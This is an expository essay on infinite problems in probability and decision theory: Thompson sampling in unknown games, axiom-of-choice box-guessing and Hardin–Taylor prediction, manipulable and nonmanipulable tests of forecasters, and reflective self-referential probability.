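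Foster and Young's theorem does not apply either, because it covers only *almost all* payoffs. Only countably many payoffs are computable, so a draw from a continuous distribution is almost surely not one of them. Wyeth and colleagues add that the oracle can influence the players' forecasts enough to make two moves exactly equal in value. The positive result therefore holds in cases to which Foster and Young assign probability zero. Whether those are the important cases depends on whether one thinks of payoffs as arbitrary real numbers or as numbers a program could specify.

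A more serious limitation is that all the players must use the same oracle. Many reflective oracles exist, and their answers can differ where the definition doesn't determine them. Wyeth and colleagues find the assumption of a shared oracle hard to justify in general, though they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture.

### When the players have to learn the game

A grain of truth is not enough for players to learn to play an equilibrium if they don't know the rules. In an example from Leike and colleagues, two agents play matching pennies without knowing the game or even that they have an opponent. Agent 1, who wins when the coins match, repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails. Agent 2 always shows heads. Agent 1 wins two-thirds of the rounds but could win every round by always showing heads. Agent 2 wins the other third and could also win every round by showing the opposite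 of agent 1's sequence.

Both agents are Bayes-optimal, and both priors give positive probability to the truth. But each prior also gives a very high probability to the hypothesis that any departure from the agent's routine will bring zero reward forever. Neither agent ever departs, so neither obtains evidence against the hypothesis. They accurately forecast what will happen, but they are wrong about what would happen if they departed from their routines. If agent 2 knew the rules, it could not hold this belief, because tossing a coin would win half the rounds whatever the opponent did.

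*Thompson sampling* avoids this trap. From time to time, the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current credences and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were certain. Agent 2 will eventually draw the hypothesis that correctly describes agent 1's sequence. It will then show tails, tails, heads and start winning, and its first win will refute the prediction of zero reward forever. A Bayes-optimal agent weighs the small chance of a gain against the supposed danger, but a Thompson sampler ignores the danger whenever it draws a hypothesis that doesn't predict it.

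Leike and colleagues prove that if all players use Thompson sampling over the oracle's class of environments, then in any computable game, repeated or not, the probability that each is playing an $\varepsilon$-best response tends to 1. Wyeth and colleagues refine the theorem by requiring that the prior weights sum to 1 and that a program with the oracle can compute them to any accuracy, since otherwise Thompson sampling's random draw of an environment might fail.

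The theorem measures success from the player's current position. If departing from routine really did bring zero reward forever, a Thompson sampler might well try it. It would then count as playing optimally, because no strategy could do better from there. The Bayes-optimal agent that never experiments would have kept earning reward in a third of the rounds.

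## Guessing games and forecasting tests that depend on the axiom of choice

A Thompson sampler can learn to beat its opponent because its observations depend on what the opponent does. In finite problems, an agent whose evidence has no bearing on what it is trying to predict does no better than chance. But in one infinite game, the axiom of choice lets a guesser name a hidden number correctly at least 99 percent of the time, whatever the number is. The axiom also affects whether a test can distinguish an informed forecaster from an uninformed one.

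### The last box

In *Choice Games*, Hart (2013) describes a game of unknown origin. Player 1 puts a real number in each of infinitely many boxes, labelled 1, 2, 3 and so on. Player 2 opens all the boxes except one, in any order, and wins by guessing the exact number in the unopened box.

Let two sequences of numbers belong to the same group if they differ in only finitely many places, as in Pruss's list of coin-toss sets, and use the axiom of choice to pick a representative of each group. Player 2 can then proceed as follows:

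1. Deal the boxes into 100 rows, with boxes 1, 101, 201 and so on in the first row, boxes 2, 102, 202 and so on in the second, and so forth. Each row is itself an endless sequence.
2. Choose a row at random, say row 37, and open every box in the other 99 rows.
3. Each of those rows agrees with its group's representative from some position onwards. Find the earliest such position for each row, and let $R$ be the largest of the 99.
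4. Open every box in row 37 except the one at position $R$. This is enough to identify the row's group, because a single unknown number cannot change it.
5. Guess that the closed box contains the number at position $R$ in the representative of row 37.

The guess can be wrong only if row 37 starts to agree with its representative later than position $R$, and so later than every other row does. At most one of the 100 rows can do this. So at least 99 of the 100 possible choices in step 2 win, whatever numbers player 1 has chosen. With $K$ rows, at least $K-1$ of the $K$ choices win, so player 2 can make the chance of winning as close to 1 as desired by using enough rows.

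In *Spooky inference and the axiom of choice*, Baker describes a street magician who guesses coin tosses. With 1,000 rows, the magician has less than a 2 percent chance of making any mistake across 20 volunteers.

### An average that does not exist

Now suppose player 1 draws the numbers independently and uniformly from the interval between 0 and 1, and player 2 uses a measurable strategy. Whether player 2 leaves box $n$ closed, and what player 2 then guesses, depend only on the other boxes. The number $x_n$ in box $n$ is independent of those, so it equals the guess $g_n$ with probability 0. By countable additivity,

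$$P(\text{correct})=\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}P(\text{box } n \text{ stays closed and } x_n=g_n)=0.$$

*A choiceless box game paradox* (Glazer 2022) shows by a similar calculation that right and wrong guesses are equally likely if the boxes contain fair coin tosses instead.

This result does not apply to Hart's strategies because they are not measurable. Let $W_k$ be the set of fillings against which the strategy for row $k$ wins. Every filling belongs to at least 99 of these 100 sets, so if they all had probabilities, the probabilities would add up to at least 99. But by the calculation above they would add up to 0, so the sets cannot all have probabilities.

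None of the sets $W_k$ has a probability. The calculation applies to any measurable part of $W_k$, so $W_k$ has inner measure 0, and the fillings on which row $k$ loses have outer measure 1. Whenever row $k$ loses, every other row wins, so each $W_k$ also has outer measure 1. Its bounds are therefore 0 and 1, like those of Dorr's lamp. The 99 percent is an average over rows for a fixed filling, and there is no average over fillings for a fixed row.

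This matters to an agent that believes the numbers are independent and uniform. Suppose it can buy a ticket for 50 cents that pays 1 dollar if its guess is right. Following Hart's procedure and buying the ticket gains at least 49 cents on average however the boxes are filled, so this plan dominates never buying. But once the agent has opened the other boxes, it still thinks the last number is uniformly distributed, so it gives its own guess probability 0 and refuses the ticket at any price. A believer in the fair lottery faced a similar conflict between plan and action, but this agent's probabilities are countably additive. Standard decision theory avoids the conflict by allowing only measurable policies.

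Baker concludes that, given the axiom of choice, the tosses are not jointly independent, and adds that mathematicians usually define independence using only finite collections of tosses. For a countably additive measure, that definition still implies that each toss is independent of every Borel event about the others, even one involving infinitely many tosses, so the restriction to finite collections does not cause the problem. The problem arises because the magician's guess is not a Borel function of the other tosses, and the definition therefore does not cover it.

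### Fewer boxes, rational numbers and more boxes

With finitely many boxes, player 1 wins with probability 1 by drawing independent uniform numbers. All rows of the same finite length belong to one group, and a random row almost surely differs from the group's representative even in the last box, so there is no position to find in step 3. This holds for any finite number of boxes, so large finite games do not approximate the infinite one.

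In a second game, which Hart credits to Phil Reny, player 1 writes out the decimal expansion of a rational number between 0 and 1, and player 2 reads all the digits except one and guesses that one. A random guess wins a tenth of the time, but player 2 can again win at least 99 percent of the time, this time without the axiom of choice, because the digits of a rational number eventually repeat. Player 2 uses 99 of the rows to estimate how far along the repetition begins, leaves the digit at that position in the remaining row unread, and guesses it from that row's pattern. This doesn't conflict with probability theory, because independent uniform digits almost surely form an irrational number, which the rules forbid. If there are only finitely many digits, player 1 can choose them at random and win nine times in ten.

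The original game does need some form of the axiom of choice. Glazer considers a team version in which each player enters the room alone and at most one may fail. Without the axiom, one can consistently assume that every set of fillings has a probability. If three players guess coin tosses under that assumption, the average number who fail is at least 1.5, so at least two of them fail for some filling.

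The paradox returns even without the axiom if there are far more boxes, as many as there are *sets* of real numbers. One can then arrange the boxes into more rows than there are groups, so two rows must belong to the same group. Glazer gives an explicit rule for finding such a pair, and one row can then act as the representative for the other. Infinitely many players can use this method to guess real numbers, and at most one of them will fail.

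### Predicting the present from the past

A similar method works for guesses made in sequence. Suppose someone has tossed a coin every day for an infinite past, and before each toss a guesser knows all the earlier results. Only finitely many tosses remain before today, so the earlier results determine the group of the whole sequence. A guesser who follows that group's representative makes only finitely many mistakes. Pruss (2015) adds a strategy that doesn't need the axiom of choice. The guesser says heads if infinitely many past tosses landed heads, and tails otherwise, which guarantees infinitely many correct guesses.

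In 2008 Christopher Hardin and Alan Taylor extended the idea to continuous time. Let $f(t)$ be the state of the world at time $t$, where $t$ is any real number and $f$ can be any function, however irregular. By the axiom of choice, all possible functions have a *well-ordering*, a ranking in which every non-empty collection has a first member. At each time $t$, the predictor selects the first function in the ranking that agrees with $f$ at all times before $t$. It succeeds at $t$ if this function also agrees with $f$ from $t$ until some later time.

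Whatever $f$ is, the predictor fails at only countably many times. Yurtsever (2026), in *Does the Hardin–Taylor Predictor Actually Predict the Future?*, gives a short proof:

1. As time passes, the history rules out more functions, so the predictor's choice can only stay the same or move to a later place in the ranking.
2. Suppose there were an endless series of failures $t_0>t_1>t_2>\cdots$, each earlier than the last. The function chosen at $t_{n+1}$ disagrees with $f$ somewhere before $t_n$, so the choice at $t_n$ must be later in the ranking.
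3. The choices at $t_0,t_1,t_2,\ldots$ would then move towards the start of the ranking forever. This is impossible, because one of them would have to be first.
4. Every failure except the last, if there is one, is therefore followed by a gap before the next failure. Each gap contains a rational number, and there are only countably many of those.

*Anonymity in Predicting the Future* (2015) recounts versions of the theorem for agents that can see the past but don't know what time it is. *How robustly can you predict the future?* (2022) quotes Hardin and Taylor's warning that their results "do not give a practical means of predicting the future".

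### Whether the theorem bears on induction

David Hume argued that no proof could show that the past rationally bears on the future. The philosopher Alexander George suggested in *A Proof of Induction?* (2007) that the theorem might be a reason to reconsider. According to Paseau's *Justifying Induction Mathematically* (2008), George did not think the theorem justified our own habits of inference, since the predictor might expect emeralds to turn red tomorrow. But George thought it proved that some reliable strategy exists.

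Paseau replies that the theorem proves only that a *function* exists. The predictor depends on a well-ordering, and no formula of set theory provably defines one for the real numbers, so nobody can state the supposed strategy. Paseau compares this to a president who is asked for a plan to withdraw troops from an occupied country and answers that some series of sentences must describe one.

Paseau (2011), in *Proving Induction*, adds that the guarantee depends on the structure of time. If time consists of separate moments 1, 2, 3 and so on, the predictor can be wrong at every moment, because the proof rules out only an endless series of failures, each earlier than the last, and these moments contain no such series. A sceptic about induction has no reason to assume that time will remain continuous. Even in continuous time, the theorem gives no guarantee about predictions one second ahead, and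 the predictor could fail on all of the finitely many occasions a person uses it. Paseau allows that if mathematicians adopted an axiom that made a suitable well-ordering definable, as Kurt Gödel's axiom of constructibility does, the theorem would answer a sceptic who already knew the structure of time.

Yurtsever objects that the guarantee averages over times rather than possible futures. If we fix the whole history of the world and pick a time at random, the predictor almost surely succeeds, but if we fix the time and the past and draw the future at random from a typical model with real uncertainty, it almost surely fails. A forecaster at a particular moment needs to succeed in the second case. The same distinction applies in the box game, where the guarantee holds for a fixed filling and a random row.

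A sceptic need not accept any probabilities for possible futures, so Yurtsever's second calculation would not persuade them that the predictor fails. But they have no reason to treat the present as a randomly chosen time, and without that assumption the theorem gives them no confidence in today's prediction. Urenda, Kosheleva and Kreinovich point out in *Unfortunately, the Universal Predictor Cannot Be Made Constructive* that after finitely many measurements of an arbitrary function, which is all that real data provide, the next measurement could be any real number, whatever value a predictor names.

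### Testing someone who claims to know the odds

Most real forecasters give probabilities, which a single outcome rarely refutes. Suppose an expert announces the probability of rain every day, and a tester eventually passes or fails the expert based on the forecasts and the weather. A well-known test checks *calibration*, which requires, for example, that it rain on about 30 percent of the days to which the expert gave a 30 percent chance. An expert who knows the real probabilities passes with probability 1. But Pomatto (2021) recounts in *Testable forecasts* that Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra found a randomized way of forecasting that passes whatever the weather does and requires no knowledge of it.

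Shmaya (2008), in *Many inspections are manipulable*, proved that this weakness is general. The result covers any test that is a Borel function of the infinite record of daily forecasts and outcomes. If true experts pass such a test with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ whatever the process is, then for every $\delta>0$ an ignorant expert has a randomized strategy that passes with probability at least $1-\varepsilon-\delta$ on *every* sequence of outcomes.

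The proof treats the test as a zero-sum game between the expert and nature:

1. Each day, the expert chooses a forecast and nature chooses an outcome at the same time. Both then see both choices. The expert's payoff is 1 for passing the test and 0 for failing it.
2. If the expert knew nature's strategy in advance, the expert could calculate the probability of each day's outcomes and announce it. This would make the expert a true expert about that process, who passes with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. (Rounding the forecasts to fractions, so that there are only countably many, costs an arbitrarily small amount.)
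3. If the game has a value, the expert can guarantee almost as much without knowing nature's strategy.
4. The guarantee covers the case where nature simply follows a fixed sequence of outcomes.

Step 3 needs more than von Neumann's minimax theorem, because the game has infinitely many rounds. Such games are called *Blackwell games*, after David Blackwell, and a game is called *determined* if it has a value. In 1969 Blackwell proved determinacy for a simple class of payoffs, and he later conjectured it for all Borel payoffs. Marco Vervoort proved another case in *Blackwell Games*, and Donald Martin proved the full conjecture in 1998. Martin's theorem covers games in which one player has finitely many moves in each round and the other has at most countably many.

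Determinacy can fail for payoffs that are not Borel. In the classic example, two players take turns choosing digits forever. The axiom of choice allows all the strategies of both players to be put in a well-ordered list. For each strategy in turn, one picks a still-unassigned sequence of play that could occur under that strategy and counts it as a win for the opponent. Enough sequences always remain to do this, so every strategy loses at least once and neither player can guarantee a win.

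### A test that impostors cannot game

Shmaya also uses the axiom of choice to build a test to which the theorem does not apply. The test uses an uncountable set $M$ of outcome sequences that has probability 0 under every probability function that gives each single sequence probability 0. No uncountable Borel set has this property. The expert fails if the actual sequence belongs to $M$ and the probabilities that the expert gave to the outcomes that occurred multiply to 0. Otherwise the expert passes.

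A true expert fails only if the process produces a sequence in $M$ that had probability 0. Together, these sequences have probability 0, so a true expert passes with probability 1. An impostor who picks forecasts at random is in effect averaging many probability functions, and the average gives positive probability to only countably many sequences. Since $M$ is uncountable, it contains a sequence outside that countable set, and the impostor fails on that sequence with probability 1.

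Unlike Hart's winning sets, $M$ has a probability under every probability function on sequences. But the game has no value, because the expert can guarantee nothing above 0 and nature cannot hold the expert below 1. Set theorists can also drop the axiom of choice and assume instead that all Blackwell games have a value. Impostors can then pass every test of daily forecasts that true experts pass.

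Nobody could run Shmaya's test, because it requires an endless record and a way to recognize members of $M$. An ignorant Bayesian who forecasts from its own prior also has no reason to worry about the test. It expects the data to follow that prior, so it is certain that it will pass any test that true experts pass with probability 1. The test is a problem only for someone who wants a guarantee that holds for every sequence.

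Testers can avoid the axiom of choice by asking about the infinite future. Suppose that every day the expert must give the probability that a coin will land heads infinitely often, and passes if these forecasts converge to the truth. By Lévy's theorem, true experts pass with probability 1. But an impostor cannot guarantee passing with probability above 1/2. If one could, the coin could land tails until the impostor's forecast was more likely than not to be below 1/2, then land heads once, and repeat this pattern forever. Heads would then come up infinitely often, but with probability at least 1/2 the forecast would fall below 1/2 infinitely often and so not converge to 1.

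Wojciech Olszewski and Alvaro Sandroni's *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) also avoids the theorem with a Borel test. The expert must announce a complete theory at the start, including forecasts for histories that never happen. Whatever randomized strategy an impostor uses, the sequences on which the impostor has any chance of passing form a meagre set.

### Tests that a computer can run

Anyone running a real test has to reach a verdict by following instructions. Hu and Shmaya (2013), in *Expressible inspections*, study tests in which a program uses the daily forecasts and outcomes so far to decide whether the expert has failed. For every $\varepsilon>0$, they construct such a test that true experts pass with probability above $1-\varepsilon$ and that no computable strategy can game.

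For each program that an impostor might use, the test includes a record of tosses that makes the program fail. If the program's forecasts are not random, every toss in this record has the result to which the program gave the lower probability. The program therefore gives the first eight tosses a probability of at most 1/256, or about 0.4 percent. If those tosses occur, the test fails anyone who gave them a probability that low. The program then fails, but a true expert has at most a 0.4 percent chance of failing this way. The test uses longer records for later programs, so the total risk to a true expert can stay below 1 percent. Programs that randomize also need longer records. Because some programs never produce a forecast, the test runs every program for a gradually increasing number of steps.

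Hu and Shmaya prove that an impostor with slightly more computing power can pass any test of this kind almost as reliably as true experts do. The extra power comes from an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop. For any number of days $n$, an ordinary computer can find a strategy that does well up to day $n$ by searching a finite list. But the first forecast must be the start of a strategy that does well for every $n$, and the device is enough to choose such a forecast each day.

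### When the tester knows something about the process

The tests so far had to pass true experts whatever process generated the data, so forecasters could announce any probabilities, which helps impostors. In an example from Pomatto, a forecaster passes if the record of ten tosses was more likely under the announced probabilities than under a fair coin. An impostor can pick one of the 1,024 possible records at random and announce that it is impossible and that all the others are equally likely. Each of the others then has probability 1/1,023, so the impostor fails only if the chosen record occurs, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance.

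The trick fails if everyone knows that the data come from a coin with a fixed bias and the expert has to announce that bias. The tester can compare the announced bias with the forecasts of a Bayesian who starts with a uniform prior over biases, and pass the expert only if the announced bias makes the observed tosses more likely. If 600 of 1,000 tosses land heads, an announced bias of 0.6 makes that sequence about 26 times as likely as the Bayesian's forecasts do. Only biases between about 0.56 and 0.64 pass, so someone who picked a bias uniformly at random would have about an 8 percent chance of passing.

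Pomatto proves that a class of processes permits a reliable test in finite time exactly when some prior over the class yields forecasts far from those of every process in the class. The uniform prior over coin biases has this property because its forecasts change with the data, while the forecasts for a coin with a known bias stay the same.

*Exchangeable* processes, in which the order of the outcomes does not affect their probability, lack this property. By de Finetti's theorem, each is equivalent to tossing a coin whose bias is drawn from some prior. Averaging such processes gives another exchangeable process, so the Bayesian's forecasts are themselves a legitimate announcement. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories*, show that an impostor can game any finite test for this class that true experts are likely to pass, but that no impostor can game a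 certain infinite test. An infinite record reveals the coin's bias exactly, and the expert's forecasts along it reveal the expert's whole prior. The tester can then check the bias against the prior, using a version of Olszewski and Sandroni's test. Approximating the bias from a finite record is not enough, however close the approximation.

Other restrictions make testing easier. *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2012) describes a test in which the expert must name a date by which they will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about future frequencies. For a class that includes the standard processes of statistics, true experts pass this test and impostors cannot game it. Tests can also identify the better informed of two experts, according to the review of earlier work in *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*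 (Babichenko, 2026).

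## Reasoners that assign probabilities to their own probabilities

An ideal reasoner can have credences about its own credences. On ordinary questions, it can know what those credences are. For example, an agent with credence 0.3 in rain can be certain that its credence is 0.3. Difficulty arises when the truth of a sentence depends on the agent's credence in that sentence. This complicates the common summary that a probabilistic reasoner can know its own beliefs and so escape the liar paradox, the contradiction that follows from a sentence that is true exactly when it is not true.

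*Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore 2016) adapts an example from Hilary Greaves. Alice's boss will promote her if and only if her credence that she will get the promotion is below 1/2. Suppose Alice knows this and always knows her own credences. If her credence is below 1/2, she is certain that it is, so she is certain of the promotion and her credence is 1. If it is 1/2 or more, she is certain that she won't get the promotion, so her credence is 0. Both cases are contradictory, so no credence in the promotion is consistent with these assumptions.

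Andy Egan and Adam Elga argued in 2005 that someone in Alice's position should not believe the boss's rule. That response is not available in arithmetic, because arithmetic's sentences can describe other sentences through code numbers, and a method due to Kurt Gödel yields a sentence *provably* equivalent to a claim about its own probability.

### Reflection with strict inequalities

In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász avoided the contradiction by making the reasoner's knowledge of its own probabilities very slightly inexact. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls the result a "loophole" in Alfred Tarski's theorem that no sufficiently expressive language can define its own truth predicate.

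Their reasoner assigns a probability $P(\varphi)$ to every sentence $\varphi$ of a language that includes arithmetic. It gives probability 1 to its axioms and to logical truths, and 0 to contradictions, and it obeys

$$P(\varphi)=P(\varphi\wedge\psi)+P(\varphi\wedge\neg\psi).$$

Such a function is called *coherent*. Each coherent function corresponds to a countably additive probability measure on the models of the axioms, the mathematical structures in which the axioms are true. $P(\varphi)$ is the measure of the set of models in which $\varphi$ is true. One can sample from this measure by going through the sentences in order and accepting each sentence or its negation with its probability conditional on those already accepted.

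The language also contains a symbol $\mathsf P$ for the reasoner's own probabilities. The reflection principle requires, for every sentence $\varphi$ and all fractions $a$ and $b$,

$$a<P(\varphi)<b\quad\Longrightarrow\quad P\big(a<\mathsf P(\varphi)<b\big)=1.$$

Let $H$ be a sentence like Alice's, true exactly when $\mathsf P(H)<1/2$. If $P(H)$ were below 1/2, the reasoner would be certain of that, and so certain of $H$. If it were above 1/2, the reasoner would be certain that $H$ is false. But $P(H)=1/2$ is possible. The reasoner is then certain that its probability for $H$ is between 0.499 and 0.501, and within every other interval around 1/2, but it gives only probability 1/2 to being below 1/2. If the principle included the endpoints, the reasoner would have to be certain that the value is exactly 1/2, which would make $H$ false. (Reflective oracles avoid a similar contradiction by answering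 at random.)

The proof that a reflective reasoner exists looks for a function that is right about itself:

1. The coherent functions form a compact set, and any average of two of them is coherent.
2. For each coherent $P$, let $F(P)$ be the set of coherent functions that are certain of every strict bound that $P$'s values satisfy. A reflective function is one that belongs to its own set.
3. $F(P)$ is never empty. We can take a model of the axioms of arithmetic and let the symbol $\mathsf P$ stand for the actual values of $P$. The function that is certain of everything true in this model belongs to $F(P)$.
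4. Suppose $P_k$ converges to $P$, and $Q_k$, a member of $F(P_k)$, converges to $Q$. If $a<P(\varphi)<b$, then $a<P_k(\varphi)<b$ for all large $k$. Each of those $Q_k$ is certain of this bound, so $Q$ is too, and $Q$ belongs to $F(P)$.
5. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem now supplies a $P$ that belongs to $F(P)$.

Step 4 needs the strict inequalities. If they allowed equality, $P(\varphi)$ could equal $a$ while every $P_k(\varphi)$ was slightly below $a$, and $Q$ might not assign probability 1 to the bound.

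The proof gives no way to calculate the function. A later forum post, *a limit computable self reflective distribution*, constructs one that a program can approximate with guesses that converge.

### Numbers beyond every ordinary number

The *standard model* of arithmetic contains only the ordinary whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. The usual axioms also have *non-standard models*, which contain further numbers larger than all of these. We can show this by adding to the axioms a name $c$ and the statements $c>0$, $c>1$, $c>2, \ldots$ A proof can use only finitely many of these statements, and for any finite selection, some ordinary number satisfies all of them, so no proof can lead to a contradiction. The enlarged list therefore has a model, in which $1/c$ is positive but smaller than $1/n$ for every ordinary $n \geq 1$.

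A reflective reasoner gives probability zero to the standard models. Let $G$ be a sentence that is true exactly when $\mathsf P(G)<1$.

1. If $P(G)$ were below 1, the reasoner would be certain that $\mathsf P(G)<1$, and so certain of $G$. Therefore $P(G)=1$.
2. By reflection, the reasoner is certain that $\mathsf P(G)>1-1/n$, for each ordinary $n$.
3. Countable additivity combines these certainties. With probability 1, $G$ is true and $\mathsf P(G)$ exceeds $1-1/n$ for every ordinary $n$.
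4. In a model where this holds, $\mathsf P(G)$ is below 1, so it is below $1-1/N$ for some whole number $N$. That $N$ must be larger than every ordinary number, so the model is non-standard.

According to the introduction to the 2013 draft, which MIRI quotes, "very little is lost" by giving some sentences probabilities between 0 and 1. But $G$ has probability 1, and the loss is that the reasoner is certain that $\mathsf P(G)$ is below $1-1/N$ for some whole number $N$, yet gives probability zero to each ordinary candidate for $N$. A believer in de Finetti's lottery has the same pattern of credences about which ticket will win. Here the measure on models is countably additive, because the missing probability goes to non-standard numbers, much as it went to Stinchcombe's added states in the lottery.

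### Keeping the ordinary numbers

Step 3 is the only step that uses countable additivity, so a measure that is only finitely additive can avoid the conclusion. We can take as axioms every sentence that is true whenever the numbers are the ordinary ones and $\mathsf P$ stands for some function with values from 0 to 1. The existence proof still works and gives a reflective $P$. We can then define a measure on standard models alone by assigning measure $P(\varphi)$ to the set of standard models in which $\varphi$ is true.

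This definition is consistent. If two sentences are true in exactly the same standard models, the axioms include their equivalence, so $P$ gives them the same probability. If no standard model makes both true, the axioms include that fact, so the probability of their disjunction is the sum of their probabilities. Reflection carries over unchanged. The measure assigns 1 to the set of standard models in which $\mathsf P(G)$ is below 1, but for every $n$ it assigns 0 to the set in which $\mathsf P(G)$ is below $1-1/n$.

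The reasoner can thus think of its numbers as ordinary, and it is certain of every truth of arithmetic. But it can be certain of each of countably many claims without being certain that all of them are true, so it loses the protection against the betting losses of the fair lottery.

However, the reasoner would pay the same for a bet on any single sentence under either measure, since both measures come from the same $P$. They disagree only about infinite combinations of sentences, such as "$G$ is true, and $\mathsf P(G)$ exceeds 1/2, and 2/3, and 3/4, and so on". This combination has probability 1 under the countably additive measure and 0 under the other. The reasoner's credences about $N$ are so odd because of the reflection principle, not the choice between the two measures.

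### Trusting one's own coherence

So far, the reflection principle has been a fact about the reasoner that the reasoner need not believe. Let $R$ be the statement that $\mathsf P$ is coherent and satisfies the reflection principle for all sentences and intervals. No coherent, reflective $P$ can assign $R$ positive probability.

Suppose $R$ is true in some model. If $\mathsf P(G)$ were below 1 in that model, the statement $\mathsf P(G)<1$ would have probability 1 by reflection, and so would $G$ by coherence. So $\mathsf P(G)$ must be 1, and $G$ is false in that model. But the reasoner gives $G$ probability 1, so it gives $R$ probability 0. It also cannot come to trust itself by learning, because conditioning never raises a probability of zero.

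A coherent reasoner can be certain of $R$ if it is mistaken about itself. For example, it could be certain that its probabilities are those of some reflective function when they are actually different.

A weaker principle requires only that whenever $\mathsf P(\varphi)$ lies between $a$ and $b$, $\mathsf P$ gives probability above $1-\varepsilon$ to $\mathsf P(\varphi)$ lying between $a-\varepsilon$ and $b+\varepsilon$. A reflective reasoner is certain of this for any particular sentence, interval and positive fraction $\varepsilon$. That does not make it certain of the general principle, because such a reasoner can be certain of every instance of a general claim and also certain that the claim is false.

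Another form of self-trust sets the probability of $\varphi$, given that one's probability for $\varphi$ is $a$, equal to $a$. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen called this uncontroversial. In *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability*, Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2022) prove that it is inconsistent as an axiom if the reasoner is certain of whatever its axioms prove, even with only finite additivity. Take a sentence $G$ that is equivalent to $\mathsf P(G)\neq 1$. Given $\mathsf P(G)=1$, the axiom requires $G$ to have probability 1, but $G$ is false in that case. The reasoner must therefore give $\mathsf P(G)=1$ probability zero, and so give $G$ probability 1. Having proved this, it must also be certain that $\mathsf P(G)=1$, which contradicts giving that statement probability zero.

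### Countable additivity over the numbers

A reasoner that moves safely from instances to general claims must satisfy the *Gaifman condition*, named after the logician Haim Gaifman:

$$P\big(\exists n\,\varphi(n)\big)=\lim_{n\to\infty}P\big(\varphi(0)\vee\varphi(1)\vee\cdots\vee\varphi(n)\big).$$

Campbell-Moore reports a theorem of Gaifman and Marc Snir that a coherent function satisfies this condition exactly when it comes from a countably additive measure on standard models. A reflective reasoner therefore violates the condition.

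Giving up the reflection principle does not solve the problem. Cieśliński and colleagues compare two systems of axioms, both with the rule that anything provable has probability 1. The finitely additive one is true under an interpretation with ordinary numbers. The other, which adds the Gaifman condition, is consistent but *omega-inconsistent*, meaning it proves a claim for each of 0, 1, 2 and so on, but also proves that the claim fails for some number. They consider this "almost as bad as full inconsistency".

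The argument comes from the philosopher Vann McGee, who also devised the infinite book of coin bets. Let $\gamma$ be true exactly when the reasoner lacks certainty at one or more levels, where level 1 is being certain of $\gamma$, level 2 is being certain that one is certain of $\gamma$, and so on.

1. Suppose $\gamma$ is false. The reasoner is then certain of $\gamma$, and also certain of each level.
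2. By the Gaifman condition, it is certain that all the levels hold, and so certain that $\gamma$ is false. It cannot be certain of both, so $\gamma$ is true.
3. This is a proof, so the reasoner is certain of $\gamma$. That is provable too, so it is certain that it is certain, and so on through every ordinary level.
4. But $\gamma$ is true only if some level fails, and no ordinary level does.

Campbell-Moore uses this argument to rule out a natural interpretation of self-referential probability. The interpretation has a set of possible worlds, much like the types in a Bayesian game, each with a probability measure over all the worlds. "The probability of $\varphi$ is at least $r$" should be true at a world exactly when that world's measure gives at least $r$ to the set of worlds where $\varphi$ is true. No assignment of truth values achieves this if every world contains only the ordinary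 whole numbers and every measure is countably additive. This holds even with finitely many worlds, because every measure on a finite set is countably additive and there are still infinitely many whole numbers. Campbell-Moore leaves open whether merely finitely additive measures on infinitely many worlds could work.

A theory can keep both countable additivity and the ordinary numbers if it gives up single-valued probabilities. In *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, Campbell-Moore (2015) starts with sentences that do not mention truth or probability, then settles sentences about the probabilities of those, and so on. Some sentences never get a truth value. Suppose there are three equally likely worlds, and a sentence is true in one, false in another and unsettled in the third. Its probability is then the range from 1/3 to 2/3. The claim that its probability is at least 0.3 is true,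 the claim that it is at least 0.7 is false, and the claim that it is at least 0.5 is unsettled.

If the measures are countably additive, the lower and upper ends of these ranges both satisfy the Gaifman condition. The reasoner also keeps a form of self-knowledge if each world's measure assigns probability 1 to the set of worlds with that same measure. Then, if it is *true*, in the sense of this construction, that the probability of $\varphi$ is at least $r$, the reasoner is certain that it is. However, some logical truths no longer have probability 1. If $\lambda$ is the liar sentence, the range for "$\lambda$ or not $\lambda$" can be the whole interval from 0 to 1.

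### Believing that something will eventually happen

For claims about arithmetic alone, one can also secure the right general beliefs by including every arithmetic truth among the axioms, as above, or by allowing infinitely long sentences, so that the reasoner can be certain that every number is 0 or 1 or 2 and so on. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) proves that under an infinitary version of the axioms, a countably additive reasoner gives probability 1 to every sentence that is true of the standard numbers. A countably additive reasoner that satisfies the reflection principle cannot accept those axioms, because it is certain that some numbers are not on the list 0, 1, 2 and so on.

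General claims about the reasoner's own probabilities remain a problem, and they can affect what it does. Suppose an agent should press a button once, on any day, and consults a fixed reflective function $P$. Each day it waits if $P$ gives probability at least 0.99 to its pressing on a later day, and otherwise it presses. If there is a deadline on day 100, the agent presses by then, because it is certain it will not press after the deadline.

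Without a deadline, the agent may wait forever. Some reflective functions assign probability 1, for every ordinary $n$, to the claim that the agent presses the button after day $n$. The fixed-point proof still works if we consider only coherent functions with this property. An agent that uses such a function waits every day. By reflection, it is certain for each ordinary day that it will wait on that day, but it is also certain that it will eventually press the button.

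The reflection principle permits this failure but does not force it, since other reflective functions lead the agent to press the button promptly. The Gaifman condition would rule the failure out. Under that condition, the probability of pressing after day $n$ would have to shrink to zero as $n$ grew, so on some ordinary day it would be below 0.99 and the agent would press the button.

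## Whether the infinite cases matter for finite reasoners

The agent that waits forever to press its button will press it in time if it has a deadline. Many other failures in infinite problems also need an endless supply of days, tickets, moves or boxes. A critic can dismiss these failures as artefacts, because people and computers make finitely many observations and choose among finitely many options, and so only face problems in which the simple summaries are theorems. One can test this objection by limiting the size of an infinite problem, solving it, and seeing what happens as the limit grows.

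### A lottery with a million tickets

Dubins paired a fair lottery on all the whole numbers with a hypothesis $H$ that every possible draw confirmed. Suppose the lottery has only 1,000,000 tickets. If $H$ is true, the machine still draws $n$ with probability $2^{-n}$, and if $H$ is false, every number from 1 to 1,000,000 is equally likely. The prior for $H$ is 1/2. After seeing one of these numbers, the agent's credence is

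$$P(H\mid n)=\frac{2^{-n}}{2^{-n}+10^{-6}}.$$

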